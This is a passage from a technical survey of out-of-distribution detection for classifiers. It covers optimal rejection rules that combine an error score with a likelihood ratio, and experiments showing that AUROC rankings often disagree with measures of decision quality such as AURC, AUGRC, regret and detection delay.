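where the user chooses the weight w. The paper's main theorem gives the optimal score for any fixed classifier, whether or not it is the Bayes classifier:

r(x) + w(1 − α)/(1 − w) × g(x).

With w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, for example, the multiplier of g is 0.9.

Xia and Bouganis had proposed a different way of combining two scores, called SIRC, which multiplies the classifier's uncertainty by a factor that grows as the input looks more OOD. This works well in practice, but it isn't optimal when both scores are ideal. If the classifier's uncertainty is zero, the product is zero however OOD the input looks, whereas a sum can still be high enough to reject the input.

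Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, instead limit the share of all inputs, ID and OOD together, that the system may reject. This suits a clinic where one doctor reviews every rejected image. The optimal rule again compares a weighted sum of r and g with a threshold. It reduces to Chow's rule if the weight on g is zero, and to the Neyman-Pearson test if the weight on r is zero.

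### One lemma for all of these problems

These results look alike because they are instances of one lemma, which Průša and Franc (2024), in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, prove for a general problem: minimise ∫ R(x) c(x) dx, while keeping ∫ p(x) c(x) dx at or above one limit and ∫ q(x) c(x) dx at or below another. R, p and q can be any non-negative functions with finite integrals. Some optimal solution accepts x when

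R(x)/p(x) + μ q(x)/p(x) < λ

and rejects it when the left side is larger than λ. On the boundary, it may have to toss a coin.

| Problem | R | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman-Pearson | p_out | p_in | None | g |
| Lowest selective risk with limited rejections, no OOD inputs | r p_in | p_in | None | r |
| The same with a limit on misses | r p_in | p_in | p_out | r + μg |

Selective risk is a fraction, but it fits this form because its denominator, the share of ID inputs accepted, can be treated as a constant. If a detector accepts more ID inputs than it has to, multiplying all its acceptance probabilities by the same number below 1 leaves the selective risk unchanged and lets through fewer OOD inputs. Some optimal detector therefore accepts exactly the minimum share of ID inputs.

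Průša and Franc prove this geometrically, by plotting each input as a point with g(x) on one axis and r(x) on the other. An optimal detector can't accept a point while rejecting another that has both a lower g and a lower r, because replacing a little of the accepted point with the rejected one would reduce both the risk and the misses. It also can't accept a point while rejecting two others if some mixture of those two is lower on both axes. They rule out a list of such arrangements and show that the only remaining possibility is for a straight line, r + μg = λ, to separate the accepted points from the rejected ones.

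### Estimating the two scores

To use the rule, a designer needs estimates of r and g. A classifier's softmax output gives an estimate of r, though it may be a poor one. Estimating g is still difficult because p_out is unknown. *SCOD* proves that no algorithm can learn this problem from ID data alone if it has to work for every pair of distributions, except in the trivial case where every option open to the algorithm rejects the same inputs. The best detector depends on p_out, but the learner's output can't, because its training data contains no OOD inputs.

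The paper calls attempts to get around this without assumptions about the data "futile". That is right for a guarantee that covers every possible p_out. But, as with the results of Garov and Chaudhuri, assumptions such as a known gap between ID and OOD inputs may make learning possible.

Franc and colleagues propose to get the missing information from unlabelled inputs recorded while the classifier is in use, which are a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. They train a second classifier to tell these recorded inputs from known ID ones. If there are equally many of each and a share π of the recorded inputs are OOD, the ideal odds that x comes from the recording are

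odds(x) = π g(x) + 1 − π.

The designer can solve this for g(x). With π = 0.1, odds of 2.5 give g(x) = (2.5 − 0.9)/0.1 = 16. The odds can't fall below 1 − π, and they reach that floor only for inputs that p_out never produces. To estimate π, the method replaces the usual sigmoid at the end of the second classifier with one that has an adjustable floor, and learns the floor from the data. This form is exact if the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

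Dividing by a small π magnifies any error in the odds. The cost-based rule then multiplies g by π/(1 − π). If prevalence hasn't changed, this cancels most of the magnification, so the final score can be accurate even when g isn't. The more serious limitation is that the recording contains only the kinds of OOD input that have already arrived.

Narasimhan and colleagues offer one estimator that also learns from such a mixture and another that needs only ID data. The ID-only estimator substitutes any existing confidence score and OOD score for the true quantities in the optimal rule. They prove that the extra loss is small if the estimates are accurate on average, both for the class probabilities and for the probability that an input is ID rather than OOD.

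This is a stronger requirement than a good ROC curve. A strictly increasing rescaling of an OOD score doesn't affect its ROC curve, but it changes the sum of the score and r. In the example with three types of input, a designer might replace g with log g and keep the same μ. The AUROC is still 0.885, but the total for strange inputs falls from 0.94 to 0.25, below the total for ambiguous ones. If the loss for rejecting an ID input is 0.6, the system would now answer on strange inputs and its loss would rise from 0.125 to 0.141. Existing OOD scores are rarely estimates of g, so a designer who adds one to r has to convert it to the right scale or tune the weight, and tuning requires some OOD examples.

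*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) doesn't add the scores, and instead lets the system answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score each pass their own threshold. With ideal scores, this is worse than using the sum, because it can accept an input that is moderately doubtful in both ways. If e₁ is 0.2 and μ is 0.053, an input with r = 0.15 and g = 2 has a total r + μg of about 0.26, so the system should reject it, although neither part exceeds 0.2. But separate thresholds depend only on how each score orders the inputs, so the scores' scales don't matter. This may be more useful in practice than optimality with ideal scores.

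They also argue that a single number can hardly identify both OOD inputs and classification errors. However, the single number r + μg is optimal once the designer has fixed the costs and the prevalence. Keeping both scores is still useful because μ changes with the costs and the prevalence, and no one can recover r and g from that number alone.

Narasimhan and colleagues show that the maximum-softmax baseline, which does without g, can fail badly. Suppose a classifier knows three classes, and a fourth, unknown class also appears in use. One input is equally likely to belong to any of the four. Another has a 97% chance of belonging to the unknown class and a 1% chance of belonging to each of the others. A classifier trained on the three known classes ideally gives each of those classes a probability of one third for both inputs, so the baseline can't tell the inputs apart at any threshold.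 This is a worst case, since inputs from new classes often do make a classifier less confident.

### Testing "correct" against "wrong"

Changing the hypotheses makes this a Neyman-Pearson problem again. In *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), the null hypothesis is that the classifier's answer is correct, and the alternative is that it is wrong. Let p_c be the distribution of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w the distribution of inputs it gets wrong, whether or not those inputs are out-of-distribution. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score is p_w(x)/p_c(x), in the sense that no other score catches more wrong answers while withholding the same share of correct ones.

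If every answer to an OOD input counts as wrong and r(x) is the chance of error on an ID input, then

p_w(x)/p_c(x) is proportional to (r(x) + π/(1 − π) × g(x)) / (1 − r(x)).

This ratio rises with the total chance of a wrong answer, so it gives the same order as the score for equal costs. Testing the new hypotheses therefore combines r and g automatically.

They also lead to a different ROC curve, which plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of correct answers withheld. In the three-type example, the area under this curve is 0.847 for the likelihood ratio p_w/p_c, 0.846 for r and 0.42 for g. The best possible OOD detector is worse than chance at finding wrong answers because about half of them come from ambiguous inputs, which have the lowest values of g.

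Heng and Soh also prove that the maximum softmax probability is optimal for this test if it is calibrated, meaning that it equals the true chance of a correct answer for each input. This is compatible with the failure that Narasimhan and colleagues describe. The theorem requires probabilities that are right for the mixture of ID and OOD inputs the classifier receives in use, and their classifier's probabilities are right only for ID inputs. If the softmax also puts almost all of its probability on two classes, the gap between the two largest logits is optimal too.

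They propose other scores that don't rely on calibration. These compare an input's distance from the training examples that the classifier gets right with its distance from those it gets wrong. One version is optimal if the network's features follow a normal distribution in each group. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly gets few examples wrong, so a designer may need held-out data to measure the second distance.

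The simpler form uses the distribution p_w, which includes the errors on OOD inputs and so is as unknown as p_out. This distribution also changes with prevalence and whenever the classifier is retrained. The two error rates treat all wrong answers as equally bad, so a designer whose classifier makes some mistakes that are much worse than others still needs the version with costs.

A detector can also decline to decide whether an input is OOD. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) considers a choice between two classes with a limit on each error rate, where both rates count only the inputs that receive a decision. The rule that leaves the fewest inputs undecided sets two thresholds on the likelihood ratio and makes no decision between them. An OOD detector using this rule would accept inputs with a low g, flag those with a high g and pass the rest to a person.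 For the normal distributions with means 0 and 2, keeping both rates at 5% leaves about 43% of inputs undecided. The paper's method for setting the thresholds from finite samples requires labelled examples of both classes, which a designer rarely has for OOD inputs.

### When some OOD inputs do more harm than others

The cost-based rule assigns the same penalty, e₂, to every answer on an OOD input. This suits inputs from new classes, where every answer is wrong, but not images that differ from the training images only in appearance, since the classifier may label many of them correctly. Guérin and colleagues judge a monitor against the classifier's errors, and they note that the ideal monitor therefore changes when the classifier is replaced. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts this view for a camera-based system that helps aircraft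 land.

The two-score rule extends to this case with little extra work. Suppose there are several kinds of OOD input. Kind j makes up a share π_j of all inputs, has density p_j, and costs a_j if the system answers and b_j if it rejects. Let π be the total share of OOD inputs and g_j(x) = p_j(x)/p_in(x). Comparing the cost of answering with the cost of rejecting at each x, as before, gives the rule to reject when

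r(x) + sum over j of (a_j − b_j) × π_j/(1 − π) × g_j(x) > e₁.

Each kind of OOD input now has its own weight, which depends on both how common that kind is and how much harm an answer does.

Guérin and colleagues' experiment with brightened CIFAR-10 images shows how different these weights can be. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and rejecting an image from a familiar class has a loss of 0.2, however bright the image is. The expected loss from answering is then the classifier's error rate at the image's brightness.

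| Kind of input | Cost of answering | Cost of rejecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 0.196 | 0.2 | −0.004 |
| Brightness factor 3 | 0.448 | 0.2 | 0.248 |
| Brightness factor 4 | 0.621 | 0.2 | 0.421 |
| New class | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At a factor of 2, the difference is almost zero, so evidence that an image is brightened in this way should hardly affect the decision. For a slightly milder change, the difference would be negative, and evidence of the change would favour answering. The figures for strong changes depend on whether the original labels still apply. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a badly corrupted picture of a dog should still count as a dog. If it shouldn't, every answer the classifier gives for that picture is wrong.

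A detector built for all OOD inputs together can rank inputs in the wrong order for deciding whether the classifier should answer. Suppose 4% of inputs are images at brightness factor 2 and 1% come from a new class. One input is 20 times as likely under the brightened distribution as under p_in and never occurs in the new class. A second input is 20 times as likely under the new class as under p_in and never occurs among the brightened images. The combined likelihood ratio is 16 for the first input and 4 for the second, because brightened images make up four fifths of p_out. But if r(x) is 0.05 for both, the rule with separate costs gives totals of about 0.05 and 0.26. With e₁ = 0.2, the system should answer on the first input and reject the second. A detector that ranks the first input as more likely to be OOD would nevertheless get a higher AUROC on the combined OOD set.

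If all the differences a_j − b_j are positive, a designer can account for the harm in p_out by giving each kind of OOD input a weight proportional to (a_j − b_j)π_j. The rule then has its original form, with a single likelihood ratio. A benchmark could use the same weights when averaging over OOD datasets, so that the average reflects how much each kind matters.

Guérin and colleagues count images altered to fool the classifier as a third source of OOD inputs, alongside new classes and changes in appearance. The classifier's answer on such an image is very likely to be wrong, so a_j is high. The rule is harder to apply to these attacks, though, because it assumes that p_j and π_j stay fixed, and an attacker can change both in response to the detector.

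A designer may prefer a separate limit on misses for each kind of OOD input, such as at most 1% for new classes and 20% for changes in appearance. If there are finitely many types of input, the problem is an ordinary linear programme, and its solution is a score with one weight per limit. Průša and Franc leave open whether the same holds for arbitrary inputs, since their lemma allows only one upper limit in addition to the minimum share of ID inputs.

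## Experiments on whether ROC rankings predict good decisions

The two-score rule implies that the best detector of OOD inputs can still protect a classifier from errors poorly, but the examples so far used invented distributions. Real detectors might do better, because a score that separates ID from OOD images well may also tend to flag the images a classifier gets wrong. Several research groups have ranked real detectors both by AUROC and by a measure closer to the decision a detector supports.

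### Wrong answers among accepted images

In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues compared six detectors on data from the OpenOOD benchmark. They set each threshold so that the classifier answered on 80% of ID images, and measured how often those answers were wrong. These are the results with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data:

| Detector | AUROC | Error rate on accepted ID images |
|---|---|---|
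| Nearest neighbours | 0.896 | 0.67% |
| ViM | 0.872 | 1.23% |
| Maximum softmax | 0.871 | 0.68% |
| ReAct | 0.864 | 0.86% |
| Largest logit | 0.861 | 0.98% |
| ODIN | 0.851 | 1.00% |

The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. ReAct clips unusually large activations before computing its score.

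ViM and the softmax baseline have nearly the same AUROC, but the classifier makes almost twice as many mistakes when ViM decides which images to accept. The error rates are consistent with a total of about 7,200 accepted images, or roughly 89 mistakes with ViM and 49 with the baseline. That gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Apart from ViM, the five detectors in the table rank in the same order by AUROC and by error rate.

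The error rate in the last column depends only on the ID images, so it hardly changes with the OOD dataset. With handwritten digits from MNIST as ID data, ViM's AUROC was 0.983 against notMNIST, a set of printed letters, and 0.860 against CIFAR-10, but its error rate on accepted digits was 0.19% in both cases. For this column, results on several OOD datasets therefore count as little more than one experiment.

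A detector also gains nothing in this experiment by catching more OOD images. Franc and colleagues capped the miss rate, at 21% for CIFAR-100, but they set the cap at the highest miss rate among the detectors they compared, so every detector met it. The table shows that ViM is worse than the baseline at avoiding ID mistakes, but not which of the two would have the lower overall loss once OOD images arrive.

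On MNIST, the rankings by AUROC and by error rate look almost reversed. Against notMNIST, ViM had the highest AUROC of the six detectors and the softmax baseline had the lowest (0.936), yet the baseline had the lowest error rate. However, the classifier rarely misclassifies a digit, and the error rates correspond to about 14 mistakes with ViM, three with nearest neighbours and one with the baseline. Retraining the classifier could therefore easily change the order.

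Franc and colleagues also report OSCR, an older measure meant to cover both classification and OOD detection. They define it as the classifier's accuracy on accepted ID images, averaged over all miss rates. In their six comparisons, the detector with the highest AUROC never had the highest OSCR. Some of this disagreement arises because OSCR, as defined here, doesn't penalise detectors for rejecting ID images. A detector that separates ID from OOD images badly has to reject many ID images to reach a low miss rate, and the few that remain may be very easy to classify. With CIFAR-10 pictures as OOD inputs for the digit classifier, for example, ViM had the lowest AUROC and the highest OSCR.

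### A measure that also counts misses

In *SCOD*, their 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues used a measure that includes the OOD inputs a detector lets through. For each minimum share of ID images that the system must accept, they find the threshold with the lowest value of

½ × selective risk + ½ × miss rate.

They then average this value over all shares from 0% to 100%, where a lower average is better. They weight all shares equally, which is one of many possible choices.

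Averaging the miss rate over every false-alarm rate gives 1 − AUROC. As long as accepting more images doesn't lower the combined loss, the measure is therefore

½ × average selective risk + ½ × (1 − AUROC).

AUROC supplies one of the two terms, and the other depends only on how well the score orders the classifier's mistakes on ID images.

The main experiment used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ImageNet as ID data. Franc and colleagues estimated the likelihood ratio by training a logistic regression on the network's features to tell ID from OOD images. They then added this estimate to the softmax estimate of the chance of error, with the weight that their theorem prescribes. The results, in percent, were:

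| OOD dataset | Maximum softmax | Likelihood ratio | Linear combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 14.14 | 6.10 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 14.04 | 8.05 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 11.22 | 4.35 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 11.75 | 4.48 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 14.00 | 7.37 |

The softmax score orders the ID images the same way in every row, so differences within its column come from AUROC alone. The fall from 17.47 on SSB-hard to 9.35 on iNaturalist means its AUROC was about 16 percentage points higher on iNaturalist.

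The softmax baseline beat the likelihood ratio on three of the five datasets. This can happen because even a detector that separates ID from OOD images perfectly might order the ID images at random. Its miss rate would then be zero, but its selective risk would stay at the classifier's ordinary error rate, so its result would be half that rate. ResNet-50 networks usually misclassify 20% to 25% of ImageNet images, which would give a result of 10% to 12.5%. The likelihood ratio's result on iNaturalist, 11.22%, is in that range, so even perfect separation might not have improved it much. Adding information about the classifier's mistakes reduced the result to 4.35%.

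This is good evidence for combining the two scores when the designer has a good estimate of the likelihood ratio. But the logistic regression was trained on up to half of the images in each OOD dataset and tested on the rest. Franc and colleagues say that such clean samples of OOD data are impossible to obtain in practice. When they estimated the ratio from an unlabelled mixture that was half OOD, the combination still reached 6.37 on SSB-hard and 4.16 on iNaturalist. That mixture again contained the same kind of OOD images as the test, and far more of them than most deployed systems would encounter.

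Without OOD training data, the gains were much smaller. The best linear combination of softmax with an existing OOD score reached 17.40 on SSB-hard, against 17.47 for softmax alone. On iNaturalist, adding softmax to ReAct lowered the result from 7.23 to 6.76. So most of the improvement in the main table depends on OOD training data as well as on how the scores are combined.

The scores also depend on the settings. With the same two estimates, the SIRC formula scored 13.24 on SSB-hard using its recommended settings. After Franc and colleagues tuned both methods on the test set, SIRC scored 6.59 and the linear combination 5.88. On NINCO, the tuned SIRC was slightly ahead.

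### Risk-coverage curves and their flaws

A classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it answers. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on those inputs against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the primary metric for any detector meant to catch a classifier's failures, including failures on OOD inputs.

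They prefer it to an ROC curve for "correct" against "wrong" because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability given to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a higher area under that ROC curve than a softmax score averaged over 50 runs with dropout (random deactivation of parts of the network). But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout version had a lower AURC on both datasets (6.70% against ConfidNet's 7.27% on CIFAR-100), so it would let fewer mistakes through on average.

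AURC can also show that a detector does well on new classes but poorly on other kinds of shift. Jaeger and colleagues tested a detector that measures an image's distance from the training classes in the features of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 images as new classes, its AURC was 21.9%, better than the softmax baseline's 23.8%. When the new images instead showed unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, its AURC was 15.8%, worse than the baseline's 7.0%. An AUROC measured only on new classes would not have shown the second result.

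Their study also found that published rankings may be wrong because of rounding. Computers round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the most confident answers tie and can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit ones raised the area under the "correct against wrong" ROC curve from 0.859 to 0.949. A new detector could appear to beat the softmax baseline just because the baseline ran at low precision.

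AURC has a flaw of its own, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. Suppose a classifier answers on ten inputs and gets two wrong, and two scores rank the answers from most to least confident:

| | Places of the two mistakes | "Correct against wrong" AUROC | AURC |
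|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 1st and 10th | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Score 2 | 4th and 6th | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Score 1 ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in more pairs, and the classifier's accuracy is the same, but Score 1 has a much worse AURC. Its top-ranked answer is a mistake, so the error rate is 100% when the system answers one input, 50% when it answers two, and so on. In a list of 1,000 answers, a mistake in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as a mistake in the middle.

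Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, is 0.10 for Score 1 and 0.11 for Score 2. If the classifier's accuracy is a and AUROC_f is the area under the "correct against wrong" ROC curve, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

For a fixed classifier, AUGRC and AUROC_f therefore rank scores in the same order. By the formula, AUGRC also depends strongly on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC_f of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014, while one with 95% accuracy and an AUROC_f of only 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.008.

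AURC reflects a real weakness of Score 1, which would do very badly for someone who uses only the most confident tenth of the answers. But AURC counts that tenth as heavily as the coverage levels people are likely to use. AUGRC reduces this problem but still averages over every level of coverage, so a designer may prefer a partial area here too.

A score can be useful for rejecting bad predictions even when its AUROC for OOD detection is close to chance. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, includes detectors of this kind. It rates detectors on a scale where 0 means no better than rejecting at random and 1 means rejecting the worst predictions first. Every detector it reports had a median above 0. The weakest, which uses the size of the network's internal representation, averaged 0.14 and beat random rejection in 69% of settings. AUROC compares only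 OOD inputs with ID inputs, so it doesn't measure whether a detector ranks hard ID inputs above easy ones.

### Finding avoidable errors

Paplhám and colleagues asked whether OOD detection is a good test of epistemic uncertainty. They focused on regret, the predictor's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which uses the true probability of every label.

They illustrate the idea with two images. People split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the first, and the classifier also gives each label 50%. Its expected log loss is 0.69, but no predictor could do better, so its regret is zero. Everyone calls the second image a cat, but the classifier gives that label only 55%. Its loss is 0.60, all of which a better predictor could avoid. A system meant to avoid losses should reject the first image before the second. One that hands inputs to a better predictor should start with the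 second, because the better predictor can't reduce the loss on the first.

Measuring regret requires the true label probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues estimated them from datasets in which many people labelled each image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for every CIFAR-10 test image. They then ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by AUROC and by how well each ordered the test images by regret. The regret score is 0 for the best possible order and 1 for a random one. Six of the methods show how different the rankings can be:

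| Method | AUROC against CIFAR-100 (rank) | Regret score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.370 (3) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 1.858 (14) |

Across the fourteen methods, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.04 when the OOD images came from more distant datasets, such as house numbers and textures. One method, NatPN, came last on both measures, and without it the two correlations would be about −0.03 and −0.20.

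Each ranking was very similar when Paplhám and colleagues retrained the networks with different random seeds, so random variation in training doesn't explain the results. But with only fourteen methods, a correlation would have to be about 0.54 to differ clearly from zero, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate relationship.

The correlations also depend on the loss function. If the loss counts only whether the label is wrong and ignores the classifier's confidence, the correlations with regret rise to 0.53 for CIFAR-100 and 0.34 for the distant datasets. For the ordinary decision of whether to answer, where all errors count rather than only avoidable ones, they are 0.40 and 0.16.

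The OOD and regret rankings agreed better on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with many people's guesses of each person's age. Their correlation was 0.64 when the OOD inputs were drawings, dolls and animals with detectable faces, and 0.47 when they were general photographs. The reason for the better agreement is unclear. All the methods were weak at detecting the drawings, dolls and animals, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.675, although a simple classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD examples reached 0.98 with the same features. With so few methods, the difference between APPA-REAL and CIFAR-10H could also be chance. On eight other datasets, including pictures of plankton and trees, the typical correlation was about 0.2.

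By design, the regret score does not measure how good the predictions are, so it can mislead someone choosing a system. The evidential network ranked images by regret better than any other method, but its predicted probabilities were so far from people's labels that it had the highest average regret of all fourteen methods after rejection, 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG. Even without the adjustment for prediction quality, the correlations with OOD detection are only 0.14 and 0.10.

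All the regret figures come from ID images. They show that a high AUROC is weak evidence that a method can find a classifier's avoidable errors on ID inputs. They don't measure the harm that OOD inputs cause when a detector lets them through.

### Alarms that come too late

A detector that monitors a robot or vehicle has to raise an alarm soon after something goes wrong, but AUROC does not measure how quickly it does so. *OOD-RL-Bench* measures this detection delay in LunarLander as the number of steps from the start of a fault to the first alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm gets the maximum delay of 334. The paper tests eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or an engine that repeats the same action, with 20 runs per fault. Each fault starts a third of the way through the run.

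| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

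The first two measures give almost the same ranking. The ranking by delay is nearly unrelated to the ranking by AUROC, with a rank correlation of about −0.05. PEDM, which learns to predict the lander's next state and looks for prediction errors, has the best AUROC and the longest delay. When a fault exaggerated the lander's movements, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the detector based on time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

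Much of this is due to the threshold. PEDM raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the highest value in a held-out set of normal runs, while most of the other detectors use a high percentile of normal scores. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms. The delays therefore reflect whole systems, including their thresholds, and give little evidence about which score would be fastest under the same limit on false alarms.

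A short delay isn't impressive without that limit. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would go only 19 steps on average before its first alarm, less than any average in the table. A strict threshold also makes sense in a long run, because every step is another chance of a false alarm.

AUROC can also be a poor guide to the false-alarm rate at 95% detection on individual faults. For the stuck engine, the kernel-density detector had an AUROC of 0.919, but when set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it raised false alarms on 51% of normal ones. When the fault affected only one engine command, PEDM had the highest AUROC, 0.636, but its false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 88%. The time-series detector had a lower rate, 76%, despite an AUROC just below 0.5, though both rates are too high for either detector to be usable at that setting.

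The choice of measure hardly mattered for the easy faults. With noisy sensors, randomly missing readings or scrambled readings, the time-series detector had an AUROC above 0.99, practically no false alarms at 95% detection, and an average delay of less than one step. The evidence comes from a single simulated task and one trained pilot, so the size of the disagreements may differ elsewhere.

### AUROC as a test of one component

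A defender of AUROC could accept all these results and reply that it was meant to test only the part of a system that recognises OOD inputs. A designer can test the estimate of the classifier's errors separately, using labelled ID data, and then combine the two. The ImageNet experiment supports this approach, because combining two individually weak scores worked well.

AUROC rankings also seem fairly stable within OOD detection itself. In the study by Paplhám and colleagues, rankings on similar OOD datasets correlated with rankings on distant ones at 0.92 for CIFAR-10 and 0.74 for APPA-REAL. This is some reassurance for a designer who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive, although the earlier results for ODIN show how much a single detector's performance can vary.

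The component that performs best alone may not add the most to a combined detector. A component that catches only OOD images the softmax score already catches adds little, however high its AUROC. The scale of its scores also matters. Franc and colleagues found that, by their combined measure, the likelihood ratio learned from an unlabelled mixture did worse alone than the one learned from clean samples on all five OOD datasets. But after they added the softmax score, the one learned from the mixture did better on four of the five.

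A more informative experiment would hold the classifier and its error score fixed, add each OOD detector in turn, and measure how much the total loss falls. The designer would have to set the weights and thresholds on separate data. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues extend AURC to pairs of scores, but at each level of coverage they choose the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the evaluation data. Adding a second score can therefore never make the result worse, even if that score is random noise. They accept that this is an optimistic bound.

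The 2023 comparison by Franc and colleagues has the same weakness, because they chose the weight between two scores using the same data they used to report the error rate. Their combination of nearest neighbours and softmax had the lowest error rate on CIFAR-10, but it made only about one fewer mistake in 7,200 than nearest neighbours alone. Choosing the weight on the test images could easily explain a gain that small.
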